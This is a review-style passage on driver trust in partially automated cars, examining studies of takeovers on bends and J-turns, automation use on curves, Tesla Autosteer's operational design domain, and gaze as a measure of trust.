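Trust might also depend more on the driver than on the road. Morris, Schwieters and colleagues (2026) tested this for Level 3 cars in *Examining Driver Takeover Decisions and Trust of AVs at Rural Intersections*. They were particularly interested in the J-turn, a junction where drivers on a side road cannot cross a divided highway directly, so they turn right and make a U-turn further along.

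In this online experiment, 271 US drivers each watched five short videos of a simulated car passing through two J-turns, a roundabout, a conventional junction and roadworks. After each video, they said whether they would have preferred to take over and rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7. About half the participants saw versions with other traffic.

| Road layout | Trust, with traffic | Would take over, with traffic | Trust, no traffic | Would take over, no traffic |
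|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional junction | 4.12 | 63% | 4.30 | 57% |
| J-turns and roundabout | 4.17 | 61% | 4.29 | 59% |
| Roadworks | 4.31 | 57% | 4.16 | 62% |

The road layout made no significant difference to drivers' trust or their wish to take over. Differences between people were larger. City dwellers rated their trust 0.77 points higher than rural residents, and people who had driven through a J-turn before rated it 0.39 points higher than those who hadn't. Nichole Morris, who led the research, told the university's CTS in *Trust vs. takeover* that trust is a mindset and is not about how the pavement is laid out.

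That goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers analyzed the J-turns together with the roundabout, not separately. The participants watched videos at home, in no danger. The "automated" car in the videos was driven by a researcher in dark clothing, so people were judging the same human driver every time. A real system might handle a U-turn worse than a straight crossing, and people might then notice. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied roads could produce differences.

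CTS also presents education, location and attitudes to J-turns as predictors of whether drivers take over, but in the report these factors predict trust or comfort. People in the study who wanted to take over trusted the car much less, by 1.69 points, but wanting to take over and distrusting the car may just be two ways of expressing the same opinion.

General attitude clearly matters. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset of trust and comfort ratings from automated drives, people's ratings during two drives correlated strongly with their answers to a general trust questionnaire (0.73 and 0.64). These correlations explain why one driver gives higher ratings than another, but they don't show whether the same driver gives lower ratings on a bend.

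### Why the results differ

Small samples cannot explain the contrast between the two Dutch studies. In Walker's study, trust on curves fell by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or about 20% of its range. Stapel and colleagues estimated the difference in trust in the situation between the curvy road and the quiet highway with a standard error of 1.4 points, which makes a true difference of more than about 5 points unlikely. They did not report the standard error for trust in the automation, and those ratings varied more. But even with a standard error of 4 points, they would almost certainly have detected a 20-point drop, although they could have missed a drop of a few points.

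The order of the roads could also have hidden a small drop in trust on curves. Nearly everyone in Stapel's study reached the curvy road last, after more than half an hour on highways, so any trust gained with practice could have offset the drop. Among drivers new to automation, average trust was 5.5 points higher after the drive than before it. That change was not statistically significant, but it gives an idea of how large a drop the order might have hidden.

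The wording and timing of the questions probably matter more. At 80 km/h, a car covers almost 900 metres in the 40 seconds between Stapel's ratings. A 45-degree bend with a radius of 300 metres is only 236 metres long, which the car covers in about 11 seconds. Roughly three out of four such bends would fall entirely between two ratings. Drivers were in effect rating a stretch of road with bends in it, and a moment of doubt in one bend could have passed before the next question. Walker, by contrast, asked specifically whether the car could handle the curve without help.

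"Trust" may also have meant different things to the two groups. Stapel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a poorly performing system as long as they understood its limits. A Corolla driver who expects only a gentle nudge from the steering, and gets one, has no reason to lower their trust rating in a bend, but might well disagree that the car could take the bend alone.

Drivers' confidence in their own skill also matters here. The Corolla needed its driver to steer all the time, so on a bend the driver was already doing the work that the car could not do. Some of the cars in Walker's study did more of the steering themselves, and their drivers saw them leave the lane when that steering wasn't enough. That experience, along with the more direct question, seems the most likely reason for the large drop in trust.

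Finally, some of the bends may have been too gentle to affect trust. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) counts only bends with a radius below 500 metres as curves, because drivers on rural roads handle wider ones as if they were straight. The track in the 2020 field test had a slight curve of about 850 metres. If that was its radius, a car at 60 km/h would have had a sideways acceleration of only 0.3 m/s², about a quarter of what the BMW tested in Spain could manage in 2017. Stapel and colleagues describe their curvy road by its speed limit and lane width, which are not enough to determine how hard its bends were for the car.

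Sharper bends do not always lower ratings either. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022) had a fully automated car drive 24 drivers through bends in a University of Leeds simulator, with radii from 750 down to 100 metres. The drivers pressed one button if the car's behaviour felt safe, natural or comfortable and another if it didn't. On some rural roads, drivers complained more on sharper bends about two controllers that imitated human driving. The researchers found no such increase for a controller that slowed down and kept to the middle of the lane, perhaps because the human-like ones cut corners.

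The result suggests that people react more to how a car takes a bend than to the bend itself. The simulated lane-centring controller always kept the car in its lane, so even a 100-metre bend gave these drivers little reason to rate it lower. However, they did not have to drive, and they were judging comfort as much as safety.

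## Do drivers use partial automation less on curves?

Drivers use partial automation less on curves, at least on American freeways. In the main study of the question, it was about three-quarters less likely to be on in the sharpest bends than on straight road. The drop was almost as large for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which does not steer, so lower use on curves is not good evidence that drivers distrust the steering.

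### The drop on freeway bends

*Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves* (Hu, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) analysed everyday driving on interstates and freeways in two 2016 Range Rover Evoques and two 2017 Volvo S90s. The Evoques had ACC, and the S90s had both ACC and Pilot Assist, which combines ACC with lane centring. The data came from an MIT field study in which 39 people drove the cars over four weeks, according to Aftermarket Matters' *Curves pose bump in the road for driving automation*.

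The researchers sorted the roads into three classes by degree of curvature. The straightest class contained straight road and bends of up to 1.5 degrees per 100 feet (a radius of at least 3,820 feet, or 1,164 metres). The middle class contained bends of between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees, and the sharpest contained bends of more than 2.5 degrees (a radius below 2,292 feet, or about 700 metres). The researchers then used logistic regression, a method for calculating how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how curvature affected whether the system was on. They included traffic conditions in the model so that the effect of congestion on the curvier stretches would not be mistaken for an effect of the curves.

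The table shows the results for the sharpest class compared with the flattest. The last two columns give an example in which drivers have the system on 40% of the time on straight road.

| Car and system | Drop in likelihood of use | Use on sharpest curves, if the drop is in probability | Use on sharpest curves, if the drop is in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo S90, Pilot Assist | 74.6% | 10% | 14% |
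| Volvo S90, ACC | 66.3% | 13% | 18% |
| Range Rover Evoque, ACC | 71.6% | 11% | 16% |

The illustration has two columns because "likelihood" could mean odds or probability. Logistic regression uses odds, the chance that the system is on divided by the chance that it is off. A 75% drop in odds is a smaller drop in probability, but the drop is steep by either measure.

A bend with a 700-metre radius is gentle for a country road, but taking it at 70 mph requires a sideways acceleration of 1.4 m/s². The BMW tested in Spain lost its steering assistance at about that level. Drivers of the Volvo also had good reason to be careful, since the 2018 S90 that IIHS tested often crossed the line on bends that would all be in the sharpest class here.

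### Why the drop is a poor measure of distrust

In the announcement that Aftermarket Matters reprinted, lead author Wen Hu said these technologies would reach their full potential only "if drivers can trust them to handle curves". That may be true, but the researchers did not measure trust or determine whether the driver or the car had switched the system off.

At least three things could have happened on a sharp bend. The car may have lost track of the lane markings and suspended automated steering, regardless of whether the driver trusted it. The driver may have expected the steering to fail and taken over first, which would be distrust. Or the driver may have wanted to take the bend more slowly and braked, which deactivates ACC.

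The ACC figures help to separate these explanations. Drivers who distrusted only the steering could have switched from Pilot Assist to plain ACC before the bend and steered by hand while the car controlled the speed. If many had done so, ACC use in the Volvos should have stayed level or risen on sharp bends, but it fell by two-thirds. The Evoques are a cleaner comparison because they had no lane centring to distrust, and their drivers' use of ACC fell almost as much as the Volvo drivers' use of Pilot Assist. Distrust of the steering may have added to the drop in the Volvos, but most of the drop could have happened without it.

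Drivers may distrust ACC on bends too, for example because it reacts to a car in the next lane. But drivers often overrule a car because they want a different speed, as Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) found in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*. They lent 17 Porsche employees a 2022 or 2023 Porsche for a week of commuting in Germany. The cars had a Level 1 system that controls only speed and slows down for bends automatically. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note explaining why.

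The drivers intervened 3,335 times, or about once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions reflected personal preference, and another 12.3% corrected wrong data from the map or sensors. Speed adjustments at curves, turns and roundabouts made up 14.4%. On curves, drivers wanted to go faster roughly twice as often as they wanted to go slower. Drivers who press the accelerator in a bend are probably not worried that the car can't handle it. They would presumably find an ACC that holds its set speed into the bend too fast.

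In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) analysed the Porsche recordings further and found that individual drivers intervened consistently in a few specific curves on their commutes and left the system alone in others. A general distrust of curves should instead show up on most curves of the same kind. The researchers then built a version that, after each drive, adjusted its speed where the driver had intervened, moving it about halfway towards the driver's own. In a simulator test with 43 people, this version significantly reduced interventions and raised satisfaction. Neither Porsche system steers, so these results cannot rule out distrust of lane centring, but they show that many interventions can occur without it.

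Even if distrust did explain the drop in use on curves, drivers might not trust the steering too little. A driver with well-calibrated trust would switch it off before a bend it cannot handle. Switching it off is disuse only if the system would have steered through the bend successfully, and Hu and colleagues' usage figures do not include how well the steering performed on each bend.

### Did the driver or the car switch it off?

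A car's internal data show when automation switches off, but not always why. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer combined these data with video. Fourteen drivers each had a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month. The car's Super Cruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped, limited-access highways. A filter picked out moments when Super Cruise appeared to have required the driver to take over immediately. Trained coders then watched video of the ten seconds before and after each one to confirm what had happened and note the circumstances.

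They identified 265 times when the system disengaged itself in 5,514 miles of automated driving, about one every 21 miles. Individual drivers experienced from none to 52. In 89% of the 187 events suitable for closer analysis, the car stopped steering but kept ACC on. If the Volvos behaved similarly, these steering interruptions would reduce Pilot Assist use on bends but would not explain why ACC use also fell.

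Disengagements by the car were far rarer in an MIT study of Tesla's Autopilot, where the car initiated only 0.5% of nearly 20,000 disengagements, according to the news report *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (Consumer Watchdog). But a driver who grabs the wheel because the car is drifting out of a bend has initiated the disengagement, even though the steering had already failed, so the low figure doesn't show that Autopilot is more reliable than Super Cruise.

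The order of events also does not settle whether the driver or the system ended the automation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. It sets aside takeovers for reasons such as turns, lane changes and red lights, which made up about 60% of the total. In the remaining cases that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged 65.6% of the time. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so small differences in how a car processes its signals can affect which event appears to come first. Wang and Zhou caution that timing does not identify the cause of every disengagement. For example, pressing the cancel button may leave no trace in the pedal or steering data, so it can look as if the system disengaged on its own.

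Cars also differ in whether lane centring stays on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, as IIHS explained in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. If the Toyota drivers who often steered against their lane centring had been in cars that switch it off, some of their corrections would have counted as disengagements. Most drivers believe that lane centring will stay on when they steer, whether or not it does in their car, so some probably switch it off in a bend without meaning to.

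Disengagement seems to happen easily in a Tesla. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) analyzes 98 trips by two Autopilot users, in which even small steering movements and speed changes, both of which curves require, led to disengagement.

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some took over because they expected a failure, did not trust the car on an unfamiliar road or disliked its jerky steering. Others were in a hurry or enjoyed driving by hand. Some reported disengagements they could not explain. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so their answers are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how common each one is.

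### Road type and experience

Drivers use automation most on the roads that suit it best. In *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019) followed volunteers for four weeks in the same two car models that Hu and colleagues studied. Automation was on for 39.5% of the miles driven on interstates, other freeways and expressways, a higher share than on any other class of road. But some people used it for a relatively high share of their miles on roads where the owner's manual suggested it might be inappropriate.

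Use also depended on the software. The Volvos had one of two versions of Pilot Assist, and the miles driven with it on freeways and expressways doubled with the change of version. A driver's willingness to use automated steering is therefore not fixed, and figures from 2017 software may not apply to a later version of the same car.

Several studies have recorded the type of road just before a takeover, but their figures are easy to misread. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examined 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Autopilot by 16 male drivers. Nearly all were on freeways or other highways. The researchers classed a road as curved if the steering wheel stayed turned to one side for the ten seconds before the takeover. By this measure, a curve preceded 56.1% of the most common type of Super Cruise takeover, in which the car stayed at highway speed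 without much braking or steering. For Autopilot, the figure was 61.4%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of automated driving took place on curves. If curves accounted for 30% of the time with Super Cruise on, its 56.1% would mean that drivers took over about three times as often per hour on curves as elsewhere. If they accounted for 56%, the rates would be about the same, and at 70% drivers would have taken over only about half as often on curves. A high share is plausible because the definition of a curve includes even long, barely noticeable bends. About 40% of these common takeovers also came within a minute of leaving the highway or passing onto a connecting road, so many drivers were probably just preparing for their exit.

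Experience seems to change how people supervise the automation more than how much they use it. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, followed 30 people new to Level 2 automation for six to eight weeks. They used it more than 70% of the time, and this share stayed fairly steady, although the cars issued more warnings as the weeks passed. Drivers used the automation less when driving was more demanding, but the study's measure of demand covered traffic, bad weather and roadworks, not bends.

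The same project gives another reason not to infer trust from use. The researchers were surprised to find that people's trust in the automation did not appear to influence whether they intended to use it. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a large, simple one.

### Newer cars

In *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of recent cars' lane keeping on real roads, the distance cars strayed from their lane position increased roughly linearly with curvature. Drivers of newer models therefore still have a reason to take over on sharp bends, but because the error grows steadily, there is no obvious point at which to do so.

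Wang and Zhou's recordings are the newest large collection of takeovers. About two-thirds involve carmakers' own systems, and the rest come from cars running openpilot. The researchers reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as hard braking, a collision less than two seconds away or a car more than 0.85 metres from the middle of its lane. Of these, 122 (16.3%) involved a sharp curve, 7.7% involved poorly visible lane lines, and 43.1% involved rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead.

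Sharp curves probably make up much less than 16% of most people's driving, which would mean they are overrepresented among dangerous takeovers. The recordings cannot confirm this, because each covers only the 20 seconds around a takeover. To repeat Hu and colleagues' comparison in newer cars, researchers would need continuous recordings that include the bends where drivers left the automation on.

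## Does trust follow the system's actual reliability from one road to the next?

Drivers' trust only loosely follows the system's actual reliability from one road to the next. In a small Dutch road test, drivers trusted a Tesla's steering about as much near an off-ramp, where it sometimes headed for the wrong lane, as on a highway curve, where it held its lane well. Trust does change with experience, and one test drive lowered people's trust on curves while raising it for ordinary lane keeping. But drivers may not apply what they learn to the right roads.

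Researchers have to compare what drivers believe the car can do on a stretch of road with what it can actually do there. Usage figures are not enough to show whether trust follows reliability, because they leave out how well the car would have steered.

### What drivers believed about a Tesla in four places

Bhusari's (2018) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Methodology for the assessment of Operational Design Domain*, compared drivers' trust with the system's actual reliability on real roads. Over four days in May 2018, 19 people drove a Tesla Model S on highways and city streets near Schiphol airport, with a safety driver on board. The car had Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines ACC with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. All the participants had driven cars with some kind of lane keeping system before, even if it only gave warnings.

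After the car passed through a situation of interest, Bhusari asked the driver to rate their trust in Autosteer from 1 to 5. The driver also said whether the situation was inside the system's operational design domain (ODD), outside it, or possibly either. Bhusari took the correct answers from Tesla's owner's manual. The analysis covers 16 drivers and the four situations for which all of them gave answers.

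| Place | Inside the ODD, according to the manual? | Drivers who said "inside" | Drivers who disagreed with the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway curve | Yes | 15 of 16 | 1 (6%) |
| City tunnel | Yes | 14 of 16 | 2 (13%) |
| Highway off-ramp | Uncertain | 13 of 16 | 13 (81%) |
| City road without edge markings | No | 11 of 16 | 11 (69%) |

The correct answer at the off-ramp was "possibly either", because Tesla warns that Autosteer may not work as intended where lane markings branch off. The 13 drivers who disagreed were overconfident rather than plainly wrong. The result for the city road is more worrying, because 11 drivers believed that Tesla had designed Autosteer for a kind of road on which the company tells them not to use it. Bhusari suggests that they may have believed this because the car let them switch it on.

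The near-perfect agreement with the manual on the curve is weak evidence that drivers know what the car can do on curves. A driver who thinks Autosteer is meant for every road will be right about the curve and the tunnel without knowing anything about either. No driver agreed with the manual in all four places, and Bhusari's results imply that seven of the 16 answered "inside" in all four.

Drivers' beliefs changed in the right direction, but too little. The share who said "inside" fell from 94% on the curve to 69% on the city road, and it would have fallen to zero if they had all known what the manual says. This is poor resolution, like that of the invented driver who is only slightly wary of sharp curves.

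Their trust ratings changed even less. They averaged about 4 out of 5 in every place, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .332). With only 16 drivers, the study could have missed a modest difference of perhaps half a point, but probably not a drop of a point or more.

Trust varied more with the driver's habits. The more often people used lane keeping systems, the more they trusted Autosteer on the curve (rank correlation 0.87) and near the off-ramp (0.74). Bhusari tested dozens of such relationships, so a few would have looked significant by chance, but a correlation of 0.87 is hard to dismiss as chance even in so small a group.

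Drivers who had driven a Tesla before were no better at recognising its limits. These six drivers disagreed with the manual in 10 of their 24 answers (42%), and the other ten in 17 of their 40 (43%). Drivers who reported bad experiences with lane keeping systems also rated their own knowledge of the limits higher, but neither bad experiences nor self-rated knowledge was significantly related to how often they were right.

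A manual is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it lists the conditions the manufacturer designed for but gives no failure rates. Bhusari's reading of the manual is open to question too. The thesis counts this tunnel as inside the ODD because it was well lit, but puts tunnels in general in the uncertain category, so the two drivers who were unsure about the tunnel may have been the most careful.

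### How well the Tesla steered in those places

Bhusari measured the steering separately. Cameras on both sides of the car photographed the nearest lane line once a second, and software calculated how far the car was from the middle of its lane. The comparison uses the first 15 seconds of each situation, with Autosteer on.

The car's position varied least on the curve and most near the off-ramp, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = .253), so the ranking is only suggestive. Bhusari also discarded all readings in which the car was more than a metre from the middle of the lane, treating them as lane changes or signs that Autosteer was off. In a 3.5-metre lane, any car wider than 1.5 metres is over the line at that distance, so the rule would have removed real lane departures, which are the failures that matter most.

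A second measure estimated the danger of hitting something at the side of the road. For each boundary, such as a lane line or a wall, the risk is

½ × k × M × V² × e^(−r/D),

where M is the car's mass, V its speed towards the boundary and r its distance from it. D sets how quickly the probability of a collision falls with distance. The factor k reflects how much harm the boundary would do, from 0.1 for a painted line to 0.7 for a concrete wall. The first part of the formula is the energy of a crash and the last part is its probability. A car that drifts towards a wall therefore scores seven times as high as one that drifts equally fast towards a line at the same distance, and doubling the sideways speed quadruples the score.

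Bhusari also calculated the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the line if it kept drifting at the same rate. Two seconds or less counts as high risk.

| Place | Steadiness in the lane | Computed risk | Drives that came within two seconds of a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway curve | Best | Lowest | 2 |
| City tunnel | Second best | Second highest | 3 |
| City road without edge markings | Third best | Highest | 5 |
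| Highway off-ramp | Worst | Second lowest | 4 |

The computed risk was clearly lower on the curve than on the city road (p = .001). It also appeared lower than in the tunnel and near the off-ramp, but those differences are less certain after allowing for six comparisons. Drivers' trust was not related to the computed risk at any of the four locations.

The off-ramp was probably more dangerous than its score suggests, because the calculation left out the fork where the exit leaves the highway. On a few drives, the Tesla approached an off-ramp at 100 km/h, drifted towards the exit and then headed straight for the fork until the driver steered it away. Most drivers thought Tesla had designed the system for off-ramps.

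The manual, both measures of steering and the drivers' beliefs were consistent with one another about the curve. However, this was a single bend, which Bhusari classed as "not very sharp", although the figures suggest that it was fairly demanding. Bhusari gives its radius as 296 metres and the cars' speed as 80 to 120 km/h. The sideways acceleration would be 1.7 m/s² at 80 km/h and 2.6 m/s² at 100 km/h, and at 120 km/h it would exceed the 3 m/s² that UN rules allow for lane centring. García's formula predicts that the 2017 BMW would have lost its steering assistance at about 73 km/h on a bend of this radius.

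The study does not compare this bend with one that Autosteer could not handle, which would have been the most useful comparison. Tesla lists sharp curves among the places where Autosteer is particularly unlikely to work as intended. Bhusari planned to ask about a blind curve in the city, but the four situations in the analysis do not include it. The study therefore cannot show whether drivers would have noticed the difference between an easy bend and a hard one.

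### Users and engineers judging the same car

Researchers can also compare trust with capability by asking the people who built the system. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) did this at the University of Twente in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, which studied a small Renault that engineers were converting to drive itself around a university campus. The car was designed for Level 4, meaning it would drive itself in all the conditions it was designed for (its ODD) without relying on a driver to respond.

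Three of the car's engineers looked at bird's-eye pictures of nine urban situations and rated from 1 to 5 how reliably the car would handle each. Then 62 students and university staff, none of whom had used an automated vehicle, rode through the same situations in a driving simulator. As the car reached each one, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle it, without ever showing them what it would have done.

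| Situation | Users' trust (median) | Engineers' reliability rating (median) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Parked car | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Obstacle | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Roundabout | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 | Users trusted too much |
| Junction | 4 | 3 | Users trusted too much |
| Bus | 3 | 4 | Users trusted too little |
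| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 | Users trusted too little |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Users trusted too little |

Users' trust varied more between situations than the engineers' ratings did, and it followed a different pattern. The engineers gave a median of 4 everywhere except the junction, where they worried that the car might not detect a crossing truck. Users trusted the car as much at the junction as on the curve.

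Users gave the uphill road their highest rating, and few of them mentioned what the hill might hide. The engineers, however, were concerned about oncoming traffic that the car could not yet detect, and hills also caused problems for several of the cars that IIHS tested in 2018. Users were warier of the bus, the pedestrian crossing and the roadblock, where they could not immediately see important parts of the scene. At the roadblock, they were also unsure what the car would do next.

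Users' trust again seems to match the system's reliability on the curve, but the evidence is again weak. Finding no difference between users and engineers does not prove that they agree, and the two groups answered different questions. The comparison also relies on three engineers' opinions of an unfinished car rather than measurements of how it drives. Users did at least consider a relevant factor, since about a quarter of their explanations for the curve mentioned how the car would steer, which they rarely mentioned in the other situations.

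### What a test drive changed

Both comparisons measured drivers' trust at a single point in time. Walker and colleagues' earlier Twente study, in which ministry employees tried Level 2 cars, tracked trust over time. Across the 12 situations it covered, trust changed most for curves, where it fell, while trust in ordinary lane keeping rose.

| Situation | Before the drive | Just after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
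| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | +0.55 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | −0.33 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | −0.39 |
| Deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | −0.49 |
| Driver's lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | −0.70 |

All five changes were statistically significant. Trust did not change significantly between these two questionnaires in the other five situations, which included roadworks and a slower car merging from the right.

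Participants had not driven at night or in heavy rain, and no deer had crossed the road in front of them. Walker and colleagues conclude that experience helps people judge even situations they have not encountered. That would help with curves, since no driver can try every one in advance. But the instruction participants received with the drive could easily explain their lower trust in situations they had not experienced.

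The researchers count the changes in seven of the situations as better calibration. This is convincing for the deer, because none of the cars could detect animals. It is less convincing for night driving, because the researchers did not measure how the cars performed in the dark. The drop there might reflect greater caution instead.

People also disagreed more about curves after the drive than before it. The standard deviation of their ratings rose from 1.10 to 1.37, while for ordinary lane keeping it fell from 1.09 to 0.76. One possible reason is that each person drove only two of the cars, and some cars may have handled curves much better than others. The researchers did not separate the results by car, so they cannot tell whether people who drove the better cars kept more trust.

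### How trust grows, drops and recovers

Trust usually rises while an automated system works without trouble, drops after a failure, and recovers if the system then works well for a while. Researchers have seen this mostly in simulators and often with Level 3 cars, where even a request to take over can cause a temporary drop.

Trust can grow after very little experience with a system. Walker and colleagues report that participants' general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale (p = .019) in the simulator study with the Renault. They had seen only a short motorway drive and the approach to each of the nine situations. Nothing had gone wrong, but they had not seen the car handle any of the difficult parts. Similarly, a driver on a long, straight motorway may see nothing go wrong without learning whether the car can handle bends.

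Takeovers do not always lower trust in the long run. Walker and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Gold and others in which participants took over from a Level 3 car three times in 20 minutes. Afterwards, participants saw less safety benefit in the automation but trusted it more. The researchers had told them that the car could not handle everything and would warn them seven seconds before they had to take over. It did, so the takeovers were evidence that the system worked as promised.

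How trust recovers after a failure in a simulator is a poor guide to trust in Level 2 steering on a bend. A Level 2 car may drift out of its lane without warning, so the driver learns both that it cannot steer through the bend and that it may not alert them. In a simulator the failure is also harmless, and participants usually have to keep using the automation, which gives their trust a chance to recover.

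On a real road, a driver who has one bad experience on a bend can switch off the lane centring before every later bend. That driver will never find out which bends the system could have handled, so their trust in it on bends could stay low for years, even if a software update improves the steering.

The two-week questionnaire in the on-road study is at least consistent with this. Average trust on curves fell further, although this second drop was not significant (p = .011) by the study's strict threshold (p < .004). The increase in trust in ordinary lane keeping partly faded. If the participants had no Level 2 car to drive in the meantime, they had no new evidence about curves, and the bad experience may have been easier to remember than the uneventful driving.

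### Does a failure on one bend lower trust only on bends?

Neither Bhusari nor the Twente researchers directly tested whether trust follows the system's actual reliability from one road to the next. The question matters because a driver can draw very different lessons from the same failure, depending on how they group their experiences.

Suppose a car handles 90 straight segments and 10 bends without trouble, then fails on the next bend. A simple estimate of its chance of success next time is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. The table applies this rule to two invented drivers, one who keeps a single tally for all roads and one who keeps separate tallies for straights and bends.

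| Moment | Single tally: trust everywhere | Separate tallies: trust on straights | Separate tallies: trust on bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 99.0% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| Just after the failure | 98.1% | 98.9% | 84.6% |
| After 50 more trouble-free straights | 98.7% | 99.3% | 84.6% |

After the system fails on a bend, a driver who keeps one tally of its performance on all roads mistakenly loses trust in it on straight roads, where nothing has changed, and barely loses any on bends. The same driver then mistakenly regains most of the lost trust after 50 easy straights, although the car has not steered through another bend. A driver who keeps separate tallies for straights and bends becomes more cautious only on bends and stays that way until the car has handled more of them.

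Drivers can regain trust after a failure because the car has since managed similar bends, or because they have forgotten the failure during an hour on a straight motorway. Only the first is a good reason to trust the car on bends again. Researchers can't distinguish the two if they measure only overall trust.

Real drivers may react to one failure much more strongly than this rule implies, especially if it frightened them. They may also group their experiences differently. A driver might put all bends together and stop trusting the car even on gentle ones, or might blame the faded markings on that particular road. A driver who treats every bend as unique learns nothing from one bend that helps on the next.

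The on-road Twente results suggest that drivers judge the steering separately for different situations. Trust in ordinary lane keeping rose during the same drive in which trust on curves fell, which could not happen if people had only one overall opinion of the steering. Trust also fell for rain, night driving and deer. The questionnaire may have encouraged these distinctions by describing each situation separately and showing a picture of it, and the same people might not have made them while driving.

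Bhusari's results point more towards drivers having a single opinion of Autosteer across roads, since nearly half said it was meant for all four places. These drivers had just passed through each place rather than seen it in a picture. However, Bhusari did not compare their answers before and after a failure.

A direct test would have some drivers experience a steering failure on a bend, others an equally serious one on a straight road, and a third group none at all. Every group would rate its trust on straights, gentle bends and sharp bends before and after. If the failure on the bend lowered trust only on similar bends, drivers would be learning where the system's limits are, whereas an equal drop on all roads after either failure would mean they were learning only that the system can fail.

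## What does a driver's gaze reveal about trust, and how do bends change it?

Drivers who trust an automated car tend to watch the road less, so gaze is a rough guide to trust as long as the road and the driver's other activities stay the same. On bends, people look at different parts of the road even when steering by hand, so a glance that would suggest distrust on a straight road may be ordinary preparation for a curve.

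Gaze is still attractive as a measure of trust because it can be recorded so often. An eye tracker typically takes 20 to 60 readings a second, whereas drivers in the Dutch road test of the Toyota rated their trust only every 40 seconds.

### From trust to gaze

A driver cannot watch the road and read a message at the same time. A driver who expects the car to fail has more reason to watch the road than one who is sure it will cope. Less watching therefore suggests more trust, but only if nothing else has changed how useful it is to watch the road or how much the driver gives up to do it. An absorbing phone game means the driver gives up more, and a bend makes watching more useful.

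*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures of how drivers watch the road. The monitoring ratio is the share of time the driver looks at the road. Monitoring frequency is how often the driver's gaze switches between the road and something else.

Drivers with the same monitoring ratio can go for different lengths of time without looking at the road. Suppose two drivers each look at the road for 12 seconds in a minute, a monitoring ratio of 20%. One takes twelve one-second glances, four seconds apart. The other takes three four-second glances, 16 seconds apart, and could miss a whole bend between two of them.

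### How closely gaze follows reported trust

In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016), 35 people did a visually demanding task in a driving simulator during "highly automated" driving (roughly Level 3). People who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often. An increase in trust over the session also went with a decrease in checking. The second result is more useful because it concerns change over time, whereas a difference between two people may only mean that one is more restless.

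Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, measured skin conductance as well as gaze. The more people said they trusted the car, the less they watched the road, the more they attended to a side task, and the lower their skin conductance was. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted reported trust better than either did alone. The combination may work less well on real roads, because skin conductance in the Dutch road test was not specific enough to monitor perceived risk from moment to moment.

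Wang's (2018) thesis, *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, illustrates a problem with using gaze as evidence of trust. One group had a simulated car that drove perfectly, and another had one that drove poorly. The first group trusted their car more, and people with more trust watched less. But a car that drives badly also gives its driver more to look at, so some of the second group's extra watching could have been a response to what the car was doing at that moment, regardless of how much the driver trusted it.

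Petersen and colleagues varied what drivers knew while keeping the car the same. Thirty people, averaging 26 years old, rode in a simulated car at 70 mph while searching for a letter Q among letter Os on a touchscreen. The car kept its lane and speed and could brake in an emergency, but the driver had to steer around stopped vehicles. People earned a point for each completed search, lost 15 for getting too close to a stopped vehicle and lost 25 for a collision or emergency braking. The highest scorers won cash.

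Each person drove for about ten minutes under each of three conditions. In one, the car gave no warning of stopped vehicles. In another, a voice announced each stopped vehicle. In the last, the voice also told the driver whether to take control.

| Condition | Reported trust | Monitoring ratio | Switches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 27.8 | 18.0% | 0.44 |
| Announcement | 30.6 | 12.0% | 0.36 |
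| Announcement and instruction | 31.3 | 12.5% | 0.36 |

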